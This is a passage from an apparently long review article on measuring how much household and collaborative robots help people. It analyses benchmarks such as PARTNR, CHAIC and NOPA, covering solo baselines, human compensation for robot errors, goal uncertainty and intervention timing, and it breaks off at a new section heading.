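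The choice of model used to simulate the user can also affect the results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the model used. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) shows that four existing sets of checks all fail to detect when a simulated user favours one agent, even though this bias changes the agents' scores and ranks.

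The simulation could favour GAP, because GAP uses GPT-4o-mini to name the person's activities and the same model simulates the person. But sharing a model is clearly not enough to do well, since the robot that relied on GPT-4o-mini alone had the worst net score.

The experiment also counts every ordinary move as the same effort, so carrying a full cooking pot is equal to moving a spoon. The simulated person's goals hardly change; at most, they pursue one of their planned goals a little earlier. ΔV is therefore about zero, and the experiment measures only whether the robot made existing goals easier to achieve. It can't show whether a robot like GAP would get neglected chores done or give someone time to call a friend.

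Even so, the failures of STREAK and the plain language model are so large that they probably can't be fully explained by the imaginary person being moderately unrealistic. The exact savings for GAP are less certain because they come from three imaginary households.

### A different helper or tool

Someone might object that working alone is the wrong comparison. If a shopping trolley would bring in the groceries faster than a robot, it seems generous to call the robot helpful just because using it is slightly better than working alone.

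As with the robots that pressed connectors together, we can compare two helpers without knowing how long the person takes alone. Say the groceries take nine and a half minutes with the robot that carries the pretzels and six with a trolley. The trolley is three and a half minutes faster. But this doesn't show whether the robot helped at all, which matters to someone who already owns the robot and has no trolley.

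The best comparison depends on the decision. For a purchase, it is the best alternative for the same money. For judging what a robot did today, it is what the person would have done without the robot. If a trolley stands by the door, or a neighbour usually carries the heavy bags, the baseline should include that help. Patel and Chernova assume that the person would have acted alone, so the robot can get credit for saving them work they would never have done. If the robot takes over from the neighbour, it may save work for the neighbour but not for the person.

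### After years with the robot

The solo baseline can change because of the robot. Suppose someone needs 60 minutes to cook dinner alone and 40 with a robot, so *H* is 20. After a few years of cooking with the robot, they are out of practice and would need 80 minutes alone. Dinner with the robot still takes 40 minutes, so *H* is now 40, and the robot appears twice as helpful because the person has become worse at cooking.

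Both numbers can be correct. The robot saves 40 minutes compared with a day on which it breaks down, but only 20 compared with what would have happened if the person had never bought it and had kept cooking. The larger number measures how much the person now depends on the robot. A comparison with the most efficient solo plan wouldn't detect the change, because the recipe needs the same steps as before.

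People may also stop wanting to work without the robot, which makes the baseline hard to measure. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated its study of software developers with newer AI tools. It paid 57 developers to do more than 800 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

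The developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because developers avoided submitting the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

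This shows that the developers were reluctant to work without the tools, not that they had lost the ability. The same could happen with household robots. If a researcher asks people to cook without their robot for a week, most of those who agree may be people who hardly use it. Timing people before the robot arrives avoids this problem and records what they could do alone, but only a later test without the robot can show whether they still can.

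## Separating the robot's contribution from the person's compensation

Someone who can do a job alone can usually make up for a poor partner. If a robot helping to set a table puts the forks on the wrong side of the plates, the person moves them, and if it forgets the glasses, the person fetches them. The table ends up properly set and the team counts as successful, whether the robot did its part well or badly.

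A small model shows how much this can hide. Let *p* be the probability that the robot does its part correctly, and let *c* be the share of its failures that the person repairs. Then

team success = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

If the person repairs 90% of the robot's failures, the team succeeds 93% of the time with a robot that is right 30% of the time, and 97% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time. The 40-point difference between the robots shrinks to 4 points in the team's success rate. But repairs take time and effort, so the difference should also show up in how long the task takes and how hard the person works.

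### Real people with PARTNR's robots

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Meta benchmark of 100,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, or filling two cups and taking them to the dining table. In its tests with robots, 129 people took part through a web browser, steering a human figure with a keyboard and mouse. They worked alone, with another participant who steered the robot, or with a robot controlled by a language model. The robot could carry things and open furniture, but it couldn't wash, fill or switch on anything.

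One robot used Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model. The other used a model about a ninth of the size, which the researchers fine-tuned on the larger model's successful runs. Both models date from 2024, so the results reflect what robots could do then.

The researchers used 1,000 tasks from the benchmark's validation set and 1,000 from its test set, which take place in different houses. Steps here are time steps of the simulation, so they measure makespan. The relative helpfulness in the table compares each average with the average for people working alone.

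| Tasks | Partner | Success | Steps | Relative helpfulness | Partner's share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | None | 0.93 | 3,047 | – | – |
| Validation | Second person | 0.93 | 2,370 | 0.22 | 59% |
| Validation | Larger-model robot | 0.91 | 4,268 | −0.40 | 16% |
| Validation | Fine-tuned robot | 0.92 | 3,443 | −0.13 | 26% |
| Test | None | 0.89 | 3,938 | – | – |
| Test | Second person | 0.85 | 2,668 | 0.32 | 60% |
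| Test | Larger-model robot | 0.87 | 4,080 | −0.04 | 12% |
| Test | Fine-tuned robot | 0.87 | 3,403 | 0.14 | 26% |

On the validation tasks, the success rate is nearly the same in every row, but the number of steps varies by a factor of 1.8. On the test tasks, two people together had the lowest success rate but were by far the fastest.

The clearest sign that people were compensating for the robots comes from comparing them with a language model that played the person. With this simulated partner, teams succeeded on the test tasks 63% of the time when the robot used the larger model and 51% when it used the fine-tuned one. With real people, both robots' teams succeeded 87% of the time. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapt to the robot's mistakes, while the simulated person couldn't recover from them.

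The researchers' way of counting success probably hid some failures too. People could try each task up to three times, and after a failed try they were told what had gone wrong. The researchers then kept only the successful try, or the most complete one if none succeeded. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 57% would be enough to reach 92% within three tries. The averages also leave out the steps taken in discarded tries, so the results don't distinguish someone who succeeded with the robot on the third try from someone who succeeded on the first.

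### Whether the fine-tuned robot helped

On the validation tasks, the fine-tuned robot made the work take 13% longer, while a second person made it 22% shorter. Chang and colleagues conclude that robots like these slow people down, and write that the test tasks show the same effect. The larger model did slow people slightly on the test tasks, but people with the fine-tuned robot finished them 14% sooner than people working alone. Both of the fine-tuned robot's effects are about four times their standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either. If both sets of tasks count equally, the fine-tuned robot saved about 2% of the time.

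The benchmark also records how many steps passed before the first object was picked up, which helps explain why the two sets disagree. Subtracting this from the total gives the time for the rest of the task:

| Tasks | Partner | Steps before the first pick-up | Steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | None | 2,459 | 588 |
| Validation | Fine-tuned robot | 2,165 | 1,278 |
| Test | None | 2,737 | 1,200 |
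| Test | Fine-tuned robot | 2,162 | 1,241 |

Teams with the robot found the first object sooner than people working alone, by 294 steps on the validation tasks and 575 on the test tasks. After that, the teams took 690 more steps than people working alone on the validation tasks, but only about 40 more on the test tasks. The robot therefore seems to have helped with searching a house, and to have got in the way most when one person could finish the rest of the job quickly. Chang and colleagues consider the test tasks harder, which would leave more for a partner to do. Differences between the people in each condition may also have contributed.

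### How a robot can do a quarter of the task and still slow it down

Chang and colleagues define "task offloading" as the share of a task's completed parts that the robot did. On the validation tasks, the fine-tuned robot did 26% of the parts, but the whole task took 13% longer. Task offloading doesn't measure time, so a robot can complete part of a task even if the whole task takes longer.

If a person's steps were spread evenly over the parts of a task, someone whose robot partner left them 74% of the work would need about 2,255 of the 3,047 steps the task takes alone. The human-robot team took 3,443, so nearly 1,200 steps went to other things, such as waiting for the robot, checking what it had done or looking for something it had moved. Two people working together also lose steps to coordination, but fewer. The busier of the two did 59% of the task, which would take about 1,800 steps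 at the solo pace, and the pair finished in 2,370.

Some of the lost time was probably spent waiting for the robot's model to make decisions. In automated runs, the larger model needed about 4.6 seconds for each decision and the fine-tuned one about half a second. Chang and colleagues conclude that speed matters more than the model's own success rate when it works with real people. This fits the test results, in which the fine-tuned model was more helpful to real people than the larger model, despite being less successful with a simulated partner.

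The person may still have had less to do with the robot's help. PARTNR measures extraneous effort, the share of successful actions that brought the task no closer to completion. This was 9% for people alone and 13% for people with the fine-tuned robot, counting both partners' actions. A person alone therefore performed about 110 actions for every 100 useful ones. With the robot, the person performed about 74 of every 100 useful actions and at most all 15 of the wasted ones, for a total of no more than 89. This is a reduction of at least 19%, assuming each part of a task takes about the same number of useful actions. *H* is therefore positive when measured in these actions, although it is negative when measured in steps. But this count leaves out walking, searching and watching the robot, which take up most of the time.

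Offloading can be higher in the team whose robot helps less. Chang and colleagues compared two ways of controlling a simulated person and a robot. When one language model directed both, the robot did 49% of the task and the pair finished 9% sooner than a single agent. When each had its own model, the robot did 60%, but the pair took 31% longer. Extraneous effort was 4% with the shared model and 21% with separate ones, because the separate models often repeated each other's work and sometimes undid it.

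Extraneous effort doesn't measure help either. On the validation tasks, two real people wasted 15% of their actions, more than a person with either robot, but were still the fastest team. The measure also counts repairs as progress. If the robot takes a fork off the table and the person puts it back, completion falls and then rises, so the person's action counts as useful even though the robot made it necessary.

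### Completion share and gain in CHAIC

A helper is sometimes most useful when it makes the person's own work possible, which offloading doesn't measure. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC; Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark with many such cases. Its simulated people have physical limits. One uses a wheelchair and can't get past furniture in the way, one is a child who can't reach high shelves, and one is too frail to lift much. Each tries to bring a set of objects to a goal location within a time limit. The helper has to watch the person to work out which objects they want and what they find difficult.

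Du and colleagues report how much of the completed work the helper did, and how much the team gained from having it:

efficiency improvement = (share of objects delivered with the helper − share delivered alone) / the larger of the two

Multiplying the total delivered by the helper's share of it gives roughly what each partner carried. The team's gain is then the helper's part plus any change in what the person carried:

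| Task and helper | Delivered alone | Delivered together | By the helper | By the person | Change for the person | Efficiency improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, GPT-4o | 7% | 40% | 7% | 33% | +26 points | 0.86 |
| High goal location, GPT-4o | 28% | 26% | 5% | 21% | −7 points | −0.20 |
| High objects, rule-based | 30% | 35% | 15% | 20% | −10 points | 0.11 |
| High objects, GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 11% | 27% | −3 points | 0.19 |
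| Moving furniture, GPT-4o | 17% | 70% | 57% | 13% | −4 points | 0.78 |

The helper that used GPT-4o did 17% and 18% of the completed work in the first two tasks. In the home full of obstacles, the team delivered nearly six times as much as the person alone, and most of the increase came from what the person carried. Presumably the helper moved some of the furniture that had been blocking the wheelchair. Clearing a path doesn't count toward the helper's share because it doesn't deliver anything. Even a helper that chose its actions at random raised the total from 7% to 21% while doing only 9% of the completed work.

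When the objects had to go somewhere high, the person delivered less with the same GPT-4o helper than without it. Du and colleagues found that this helper often misjudged what the person wanted and kept following them around, and sometimes blocked their path. But the total dropped by only two points, and each task had 12 test episodes, so the drop could be due to chance. The efficiency score of −0.20 looks worse than the drop in the total, probably because it is an average over episodes.

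With objects on high shelves, the rule-based helper did 43% of the completed work and the GPT-4 helper did 30%, but the team gained more with the GPT-4 helper. Much of what the rule-based helper carried seems to have replaced deliveries the person would have made anyway. The team totals differ by only three points, about the size of their standard errors, so it is uncertain which helper added more. The furniture-moving results are easier to interpret because the frail person could lift little. The helper did 82% of the completed work, and the team's gain was large.

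CHAIC's efficiency score is close to relative helpfulness unless the helper does harm. A team that delivers twice as many objects in a given time needs half the time for each, so its relative helpfulness per object and its efficiency score are both 0.5. If deliveries fall to a quarter, each object takes four times as long, so relative helpfulness is −3, while CHAIC's score is −0.75. CHAIC divides by the larger total, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. This makes averages steadier but understates how much harm a bad helper does.

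The simulated person in CHAIC follows fixed rules and doesn't learn to work around a bad helper the way a real person might, for example by telling it to stay in the kitchen.

### Later tests

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) tested four language models on PARTNR, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. These models are newer than those in the 2024 trials, though not the strongest available in late 2026. A copy of the same model played the person, so the study can't show how real people would have compensated.

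Offloading, the robot's share of the task, stayed between 52% and 61% while success ranged from 54% to 84%, so it was a poor measure of which teams worked well. The robot usually finished its share first, and the simulated person went on working alone. This is partly because only the person can wash, fill and switch things on. But a robot that stops after doing half of the task could still help by carrying cups to the sink for the person to wash.

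The success rate also didn't reflect an improvement in speed. When the two agents automatically exchanged what they knew about the positions of objects each time they met in a room, tasks took up to 25% fewer steps, with little change in success. Seeing what the other was doing reduced extraneous effort for all four models, but having each model predict its partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that the models coordinated by reacting to what they could observe, and that anticipating the partner didn't reliably help. These comparisons are all between versions of the team, so they don't show whether the person would have been faster alone.

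Researchers can also keep a person from hiding the robot's failures by using one who can't adapt. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that control a robot arm alongside simulated people whose movements were generated in advance. In tasks such as handing over an object, the best model succeeded half of the time. All three models carried out the steps in the right order in every run, so their failures had other causes, such as poor timing. When the simulated person interfered with the robot's work, each model succeeded 10% of the time.

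A real person would probably do better with the same arms, because someone whose partner is half a second late holds the cup a little longer. HRIBench therefore shows the robot's weaknesses more clearly than a trial with people would, but it can't show how much those weaknesses would hinder a person who adjusts to them.

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* tested its conversational system, MICoBot, on a real robot with 18 people. People did about 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the simpler baseline. By that measure the baseline offloaded more work from people, but it also completed far fewer tasks, so much of the work it seemed to save them was never done. PARTNR avoids this problem by calculating offloading only for successful runs.

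### Constructive interdependence

Measures of offloading treat a task as parts to divide up. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at how much two partners build on each other's actions. It uses Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The team earns a reward for the soups it delivers, and researchers often use this reward to judge how well an AI agent cooperates.

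The method borrows from automated planning, where every action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other picks it up and drops it into the pot. The second cook can pick up the onion only because the first cook put it there, so the two actions are interdependent. They are also constructive, because the onion ends up in the soup. If the second cook puts the onion back on the counter and the first one takes it again, each action still makes the next one possible, but the soup is no closer to being done. Biswas and colleagues exclude such loops from constructive interdependence, which requires one partner's action to make possible an action by the other that contributes to the goal.

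They also distinguish tasks by whether one cook could manage alone. Cooperation is required if, for example, a counter divides the kitchen with the onions on one side and the pot on the other, and optional if each cook can reach everything. When people played with AI agents, the correlation between the team's reward and its interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in reward that is associated with interdependence, which is about two-thirds in the first case and about 4% in the second.

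The high correlation is unsurprising, since in a divided kitchen nobody can make soup without passing onions across. In an open kitchen, two cooks can earn the same reward by working together or by ignoring each other. Biswas and colleagues conclude that earlier research was wrong to treat high rewards as proof of cooperation.

They also counted how often people tried to cooperate and got no response, for example when someone leaves an onion within the agent's reach and the agent fetches its own. The agents ignored between 70% and 98% of these attempts where cooperation was optional, and between 37% and 41% where it was required. An ignored attempt hinders the person, who has to go back for the onion or leave it cluttering the counter. Players still rated their partners' responsiveness at 3.33 out of 5.

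Some of this may come from how the agents learned the game. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the original Overcooked fail with new partners mainly because those partners lead them into situations they never met in training. An agent that has never seen an onion on a particular counter may fail to handle one there. The person loses just as much time whether the cause is an unfamiliar situation or poor cooperation, but more varied training might fix the first problem without a new method for cooperation.

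Researchers can also choose kitchens where the reward is more informative. For its study with people, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only layouts where separate solo routines don't earn a high score. This suits research on cooperation, but much of the help people want at home is optional. The cook can bake the pie alone and wants to know whether the robot makes it easier.

### Help without handovers

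Interdependence can be a poor measure of help because partners who divide the work cleanly may never need to hand anything over. If two people each put away half of a pile of books, they finish in half the time one would need alone. Their relative helpfulness is 0.5, but their interdependence is zero. Handovers might even slow them down, because each one takes time and one person may have to wait for the other. Two cooks in an open kitchen who each make their own soup could also be dividing the work this way, so their low interdependence wouldn't mean they were unhelpful to each other.

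Comparing the team's reward with what the person earns alone shows whether the agent helped. If someone delivers five soups alone and the team delivers nine, the agent helped, even if the two never passed each other ingredients. If the team delivers five, of which the agent made two, the agent did 40% of the work but didn't help, at least as measured by soups. The person made two fewer than they do alone, perhaps because the agent was blocking the pot or because the person put in less effort.

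Interdependence can also be high when the robot is no help. A robot might move all the flour to a high cupboard every morning and bring some down whenever the cook asks. The cook can't start the dough until the robot has put the flour on the counter, and the flour ends up in the pie, so the handover is constructive. But the cook would have been quicker if the robot had left the flour where it was. The definition depends only on which action made the next one possible in the run that took place, not on whether the cook could have managed without the robot.

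Interdependence does detect whether a partner takes up what the person offers, which PARTNR's measures can miss or even penalize. If the goal is to have onions in the pot, putting one on the counter for the other cook brings the task no closer to completion, so it counts as extraneous effort even when it saves that cook a walk around the kitchen. An engineer who trained a robot to minimize extraneous effort could end up with one that never hands things to people. Rewarding the robot for interdependence instead could produce one that hands over things the person would rather have fetched themselves. An engineer using either reward would need to weigh it against the person's time and effort.

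## Helping when the person's goal is uncertain

When a robot has to choose how to help before it knows the person's goal, it can't yet calculate *H*. For example, if someone takes blueberries out of the refrigerator to make a pie, the robot can save time by preheating the oven and getting out a pie plate right away. But if the person wants a smoothie, the oven heats unnecessarily and the plate is in the way.

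Freedman and colleagues therefore treat helpfulness as a random variable. The robot gives each plan that the team might carry out a probability, based on what it has observed so far, and takes the average:

expected helpfulness = sum over all possible team plans of (relative helpfulness of the plan × probability of the plan, given the observations)

The same average works for *H* or normalized helpfulness.

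### Acting now or waiting

In the table below, the nine and six steps for the pie come from the original example, and we invented the other numbers. The robot can either prepare for a pie now or watch one more action, which we assume reveals the dish, and then help.

| Dish | Steps alone | Robot acts now | Robot waits | Robot knows the dish from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
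| Smoothie | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

If the two dishes are equally likely, the expected helpfulness is

acting now: ½ × 3/9 + ½ × (−1/6) ≈ 0.08

waiting: ½ × 2/9 + ½ × 1/6 ≈ 0.19

so the robot should wait. If the pie has a probability of 90%, acting now scores 0.28 and waiting 0.22. The two are equal at 75%.

Measured in steps, acting and waiting are equally helpful when the robot is 67% sure that the goal is the pie. At 70%, the robot should act according to *H*, but wait according to relative helpfulness. Relative helpfulness gives more weight to a mistake with the smoothie, because one lost step is a larger share of a six-step job. Steps are the better measure for someone who cares about their total time over many mornings.

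Freedman and colleagues also suggest looking at the standard deviation of helpfulness. At 75%, both choices have an expected helpfulness of 0.21, but the standard deviation is about 0.22 for acting now and 0.02 for waiting. Someone who is late for work might prefer the robot that waits.

The robot could also ask which dish the person has in mind. If the dishes are equally likely, a robot that knew the dish from the start would save 2.5 steps on average, compared with 1.5 for one that waits, so asking is worthwhile if it takes the team less than one step. If one dish has a 90% probability, asking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.3 of a step, because the robot would usually have guessed right. The robot controller in Levine's thesis asks such questions when they would reduce its uncertainty, and warns the person early if the plan is likely to fail.

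*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that the choice should depend on whether the robot can undo the action. When the robot is slightly uncertain, a reversible action such as turning on the oven may be worth trying, but the same uncertainty can rule out an irreversible one such as blending blueberries.

### Caution and boldness at breakfast

Levine's controller, called RIKER, keeps a probability for each thing the person may intend. It chooses actions that keep the team's probability of failing below a limit, Δ. The lower Δ is, the more cautious the robot is.

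Freedman and colleagues tested it in a simulated kitchen where the person wanted oatmeal, cereal with milk, or waffles, all equally likely. For each breakfast, the robot could start immediately or after a short delay, by which time it had seen some of the person's actions. They ran 50 simulations for each value of Δ, 2,100 in total.

The more cautious robot helped less because its safest action was often to do nothing until it was sure of the person's goal, and the team then took nearly as long as the person alone. The bolder robot helped more on average but failed more often, for instance by guessing the wrong breakfast and acting too early.

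Most of the change came near Δ = 0.5. A blind guess among three breakfasts fails two times in three, and a guess between two fails half the time, so the drop may be where RIKER could no longer guess between two remaining options. Whether or not that explains the drop, 0.5 is a very loose limit. It allows the robot to spoil half of all breakfasts, and few households would accept the settings in which acting boldly helped.

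The scores probably also overstate how helpful the bold robot is, because each simulation stopped when the team failed and counted only the help up to that point. Suppose a bold robot guesses right half the time and scores 0.4 in those runs, while its failed runs stop at 0.1. Its average is 0.25, better than a cautious robot that always scores 0.2. If the person instead had to put the waffle iron away and start again on the oatmeal, the failed runs might end at −0.3, and the bold robot's average would fall to 0.05. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that letting the runs continue could lower the scores. Many of the teams that failed would then finish breakfast late instead, which seems closer to what happens in a kitchen.

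### When waiting costs nothing

Waiting doesn't always slow the team down. In one Foodworld run, the robot watched the person for two steps, and the pie still took the optimal six steps. The robot used a program called PRETCIL, which repeatedly observes the person, infers their goal, chooses an intermediate goal for the robot and plans how to reach it.

The robot stopped watching just in time to avoid delaying the pie. The pie takes ten actions, and the cook had done two of them. Together, the robot and the cook could do the remaining eight in four steps. If the robot had watched for a third step, the remaining seven actions would still have taken four steps, so the pie would have taken seven steps instead of six.

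### Helpfulness inside the planner

A search algorithm such as A* keeps a list of unfinished plans and extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost. As a tie-breaker, helpfulness affects only the choice between plans with the same estimated cost. Freedman and colleagues also propose making it part of the search heuristic, where it can outweigh a difference in cost, for example if the planner ranks plans by

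estimated total cost − *w* × estimated help

where *w* is the weight given to helping. If one plan costs eight steps and saves the person two, and another costs nine and saves four, the tie-breaker never comes into play and the planner chooses the first. With the combined score, it chooses the second if *w* is more than one half.

This matters mainly when the robot plans for an intermediate goal of its own. If both partners plan together for a known goal with a single cost function, the solo baseline is fixed, so the lowest-cost joint plan is also the most helpful.

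The estimate of future help depends on the person's goal, since butter on the counter shortens the remaining work for a pie but not for a smoothie. A planner that uses only the most likely goal ignores the risk of being wrong. In the earlier example, a robot that is 60% sure the person is making a pie, but plans as if it were certain, would act now because that saves three steps for a pie, while waiting saves two. When both dishes are weighted by probability, acting now saves an average of 1.4 steps and waiting saves 1.6.

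The proposed formula for help already given leaves out the goal. It takes the number of steps the person would have needed alone to bring the kitchen into its current state, and subtracts the number the pair needed. Suppose the robot moves the toaster while the cook fetches the butter. The cook alone would have needed two steps to do both and the pair needed one, so the robot gets credit for a step although nobody wanted the toaster moved. Used as a tie-breaker, the formula would favour this plan over one in which the robot stands still. Crediting the robot only for reducing the person's remaining work would solve this, but the planner would then need an estimate of the goal to calculate help already given, too.

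### NOPA's guesses

NOPA (Puig et al., 2023) was an early attempt to help a person in a realistic simulated home without knowing their goal in advance. An earlier version of the challenge showed the helper a recording of the whole task beforehand, but in NOPA the helper had to work out the goal while the person was pursuing it. There were 661 possible goals, from fetching snacks to putting particular numbers of plates and glasses in the dishwasher.

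In NOPA, a neural network compares the home's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 guesses at the person's goal. For each guess, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the prediction, NOPA rejects that guess. When no guesses are left, or the 15 steps are over, it draws 20 new ones.

In one episode, the simulated person walked towards the dishwasher, and NOPA dropped its guesses involving apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. After the person took a fork, NOPA inferred that they were setting a table and went to get a plate, before it had determined which table or for how many people.

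NOPA chooses its next subgoal, such as "the plate is on the kitchen table", with a score that can be written as

score = *p* × (time saved) − (helper's time) − (weight × added disturbance)

Here *p* is the share of the remaining guesses in which the subgoal occurs. The time saved is how much sooner the helper could reach the subgoal than the person could, or zero if the helper would be slower. Disturbance measures how far the home has moved from its initial state. This last term gives the helper a reason to put back an extra fork it has picked up. Without the term, NOPA was only slightly slower but made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

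The score also explains why NOPA sometimes hands a plate to the person instead of putting it down. Say that the plate belongs on either the kitchen table or the coffee table, with equal probability. The person would have it on the right table in 14 steps, and the helper could put it on either one in four. If the person would otherwise pick up a plate in ten steps, and the helper can hand them one in three, the scores are as follows, leaving out disturbance because both options move the same plate:

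- Put it on the kitchen table: 0.5 × (14 − 4) − 4 = 1
- Hand it to the person: 1 × (10 − 3) − 3 = 4

The handover saves less than a correct delivery, which would score 6 if the helper were certain of the table. But it is useful whichever table the person has in mind, whereas a wrong delivery leaves them to find the plate and carry it across the room. The handover requires the person to have a free hand, which the score doesn't include.

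NOPA is less cautious about distant subgoals. If a subgoal appears only in the final goal and not in the 15 predicted steps, NOPA sets the person's time to reach it at 100 steps. Before disturbance is counted, a subgoal like this that takes the helper ten steps has a positive score whenever its probability is above one in nine.

When a planning program played the person, NOPA sped up the tasks more than any other method that had to infer the goal. A helper given the goal averaged a speedup of 1.29. In the trial with ten people, NOPA also outperformed a helper that acted on the single most likely goal and one that picked a goal at random. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between NOPA's speedup with people and with the planning program (*p* = 0.40), but with only ten tasks, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

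### Goals that nobody listed

NOPA can only infer goals like those it was trained on. Patel and Chernova point out that helpers of this kind act only after narrowing down the current goal, which may leave no time to help when there are many possibilities. These helpers also don't account for habits, so they can't predict that someone who has coffee at eight every morning will want it at eight tomorrow. Patel and Chernova's GAP learns such habits.

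Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, address the fixed list. Their system helps someone steer a robot arm with a joystick, and a language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes. After the person opens the oven, for instance, it may add "put food in the oven". The person's movements then change the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the movement, given the goal

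Suppose a cook has taken out blueberries and is equally likely to be making a pie or a smoothie. The cook then takes out butter, which 30% of people making a pie would do at that point, compared with 2% of people making a smoothie. The probability of a pie rises to 0.30/0.32, or about 94%. The robot still gives the smoothie a probability of about 6% instead of rejecting it outright, so it can return to that possibility if the cook wanted the butter for toast.

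If the person's movements match none of the goals, the robot gives them back full control. In a study, 12 people spent less time steering the arm and were more satisfied with this system than with other methods. Fu and colleagues found that people still had to correct the arm's finer movements because the skills the language model wrote were imperfect.

### Helping without choosing a goal

Another approach is to help in ways that are useful for almost any goal, such as clearing the counter. Researchers often formalize this as empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's actions influence the future state of the world. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two people locked in separate rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment even if they never leave.

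Puig and colleagues tested a helper based on this idea. At each step it sampled goals at random, ignoring what the person had done, and pursued the subgoal most common among them. Its speedup was low, and they concluded that effective help requires inferring the goal. The result is weaker evidence against empowerment in general, because the helper counted common subgoals rather than calculating the person's influence. They also tested it only with the planning program, not with people.

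*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a later version that learns which states a person may be trying to reach, given their current action, and gives the person more influence over those states. It helped simulated partners in Overcooked and in grid worlds with obstacles. This makes the method similar to goal inference, since it uses much of the same information about what the person probably wants. It can still reduce a bystander's influence, as the assistants in Yang and colleagues' grid did.

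### When to step in

Even a robot that knows the person's goal has to decide when to help, because bringing a knife saves nothing if the person has already fetched one. In *Assistance Without Interruption*, the robot receives the person's whole list of steps in advance and picks both an action and the step at which to do it. The paper's method saved an average of 29.4 simulator steps per task, compared with 20.1 for the best alternative. On a task that involved cutting a tomato, the saving fell from 29 steps to 19 when the model learned only which action to choose and a simpler rule picked the time.

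But 95% of the training episodes contain at least one moment when the robot should help, so this mostly tests whether the robot finds the right moment and hardly tests whether it holds back. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In its main example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent while his mistake makes no difference, and fetch the apple from the refrigerator once his search fails.

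The existing models tested rarely intervened. They correctly held back in 87% to 100% of the cases where no help was needed, but stepped in at the right time in at most 12% of the cases where it was. One model never intervened, which gives an average of 50% over the two rates. GPT-5.4 averaged 55%. The researchers' own system, which tracks where each person believes objects are, intervened in time in about 36% of cases and averaged 68%. It completed the task in only 14% of episodes, so it often noticed that someone needed help but failed to provide it.

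*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang et al., October 2026) describes a system that watches continuously and treats staying silent as a decision. A small model decides several times a second whether to respond, while a larger one follows the scene and works out what to say or do. This keeps the delay to about one second. In the same tests, general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took 15 to 20 seconds to respond, easily long enough for a pot to boil over, partly because of network transfer.

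The researchers scored the timing of responses to videos with F1, which penalizes both missed moments and unnecessary responses. The system scored 42.4% when it was told what kind of event to look for and 33.5% when it had only a standing role. The videos were the same, so the nine-point difference is roughly how much the score drops when the system isn't told what to look for. It had the highest score of any system tested in both conditions.

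When given only a standing role, the system made 0.18 unmatched responses per minute, compared with 7.65 for its closest competitor. At 0.18 per minute, it would still make about 11 an hour in a home. The rate might be lower there, because the test videos contain events that call for a response and much of an ordinary day doesn't.

The team also tested 60 cases with a small robot called Reachy Mini. Its average timing error was between 1.3 and 2 seconds, depending on the type of case. The best competing model was almost as accurate for warnings (1.6 seconds), but was off by 5.5 seconds when guiding someone through an activity and by 9 seconds when it had to notice a need and approach the person. Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response in a recorded video doesn't establish a physical benefit. Nobody measured how the people would have managed without the robot, so the results can't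 be used to calculate how much it helped them.

Scores like F1 also treat every missed moment as equally bad, although the right amount of caution depends on what is at stake. If stepping in saves *b* when the person needs it and costs them *c* when they don't, it helps on average when its probability *p* of being needed satisfies

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

A warning that takes ten seconds to hear and could prevent ten minutes of cleaning the stove is worth giving even if the probability that it's needed is only 2%. Fetching butter saves 20 seconds if the person needs it but takes 40 seconds to undo if they don't, so it is worth doing only if the probability that they need it is above 67%. A robot that used the same threshold for both would either fail to give useful warnings or fetch butter when the person probably doesn't need it.

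The person's reaction also matters, because people generally want some say in when a robot helps. The benchmark *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which the robot has too little evidence to approach someone and should stay available without interrupting. It also tests whether a warning reaches the right person in time for them to act, and whether the robot stops when someone declines its offer.

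## How people judge a robot's help

People can find a robot helpful even if it saved them nothing, or resent one that saved them ten minutes. Freedman and colleagues expected that people's opinions might differ from their measure, because people "do not always perceive things computationally". They left comparing the two to future work, and thought the measure would be useful for judging robot partners only if it matched people's expectations.

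Nobody seems to have published a study of whether *H*, calculated for each person from their own solo baseline, correlates with the same people's ratings of how helpful the robot was. But researchers often collect ratings alongside times or counts of actions, and one team also timed the same people working alone.

### Ratings, interviews and choices

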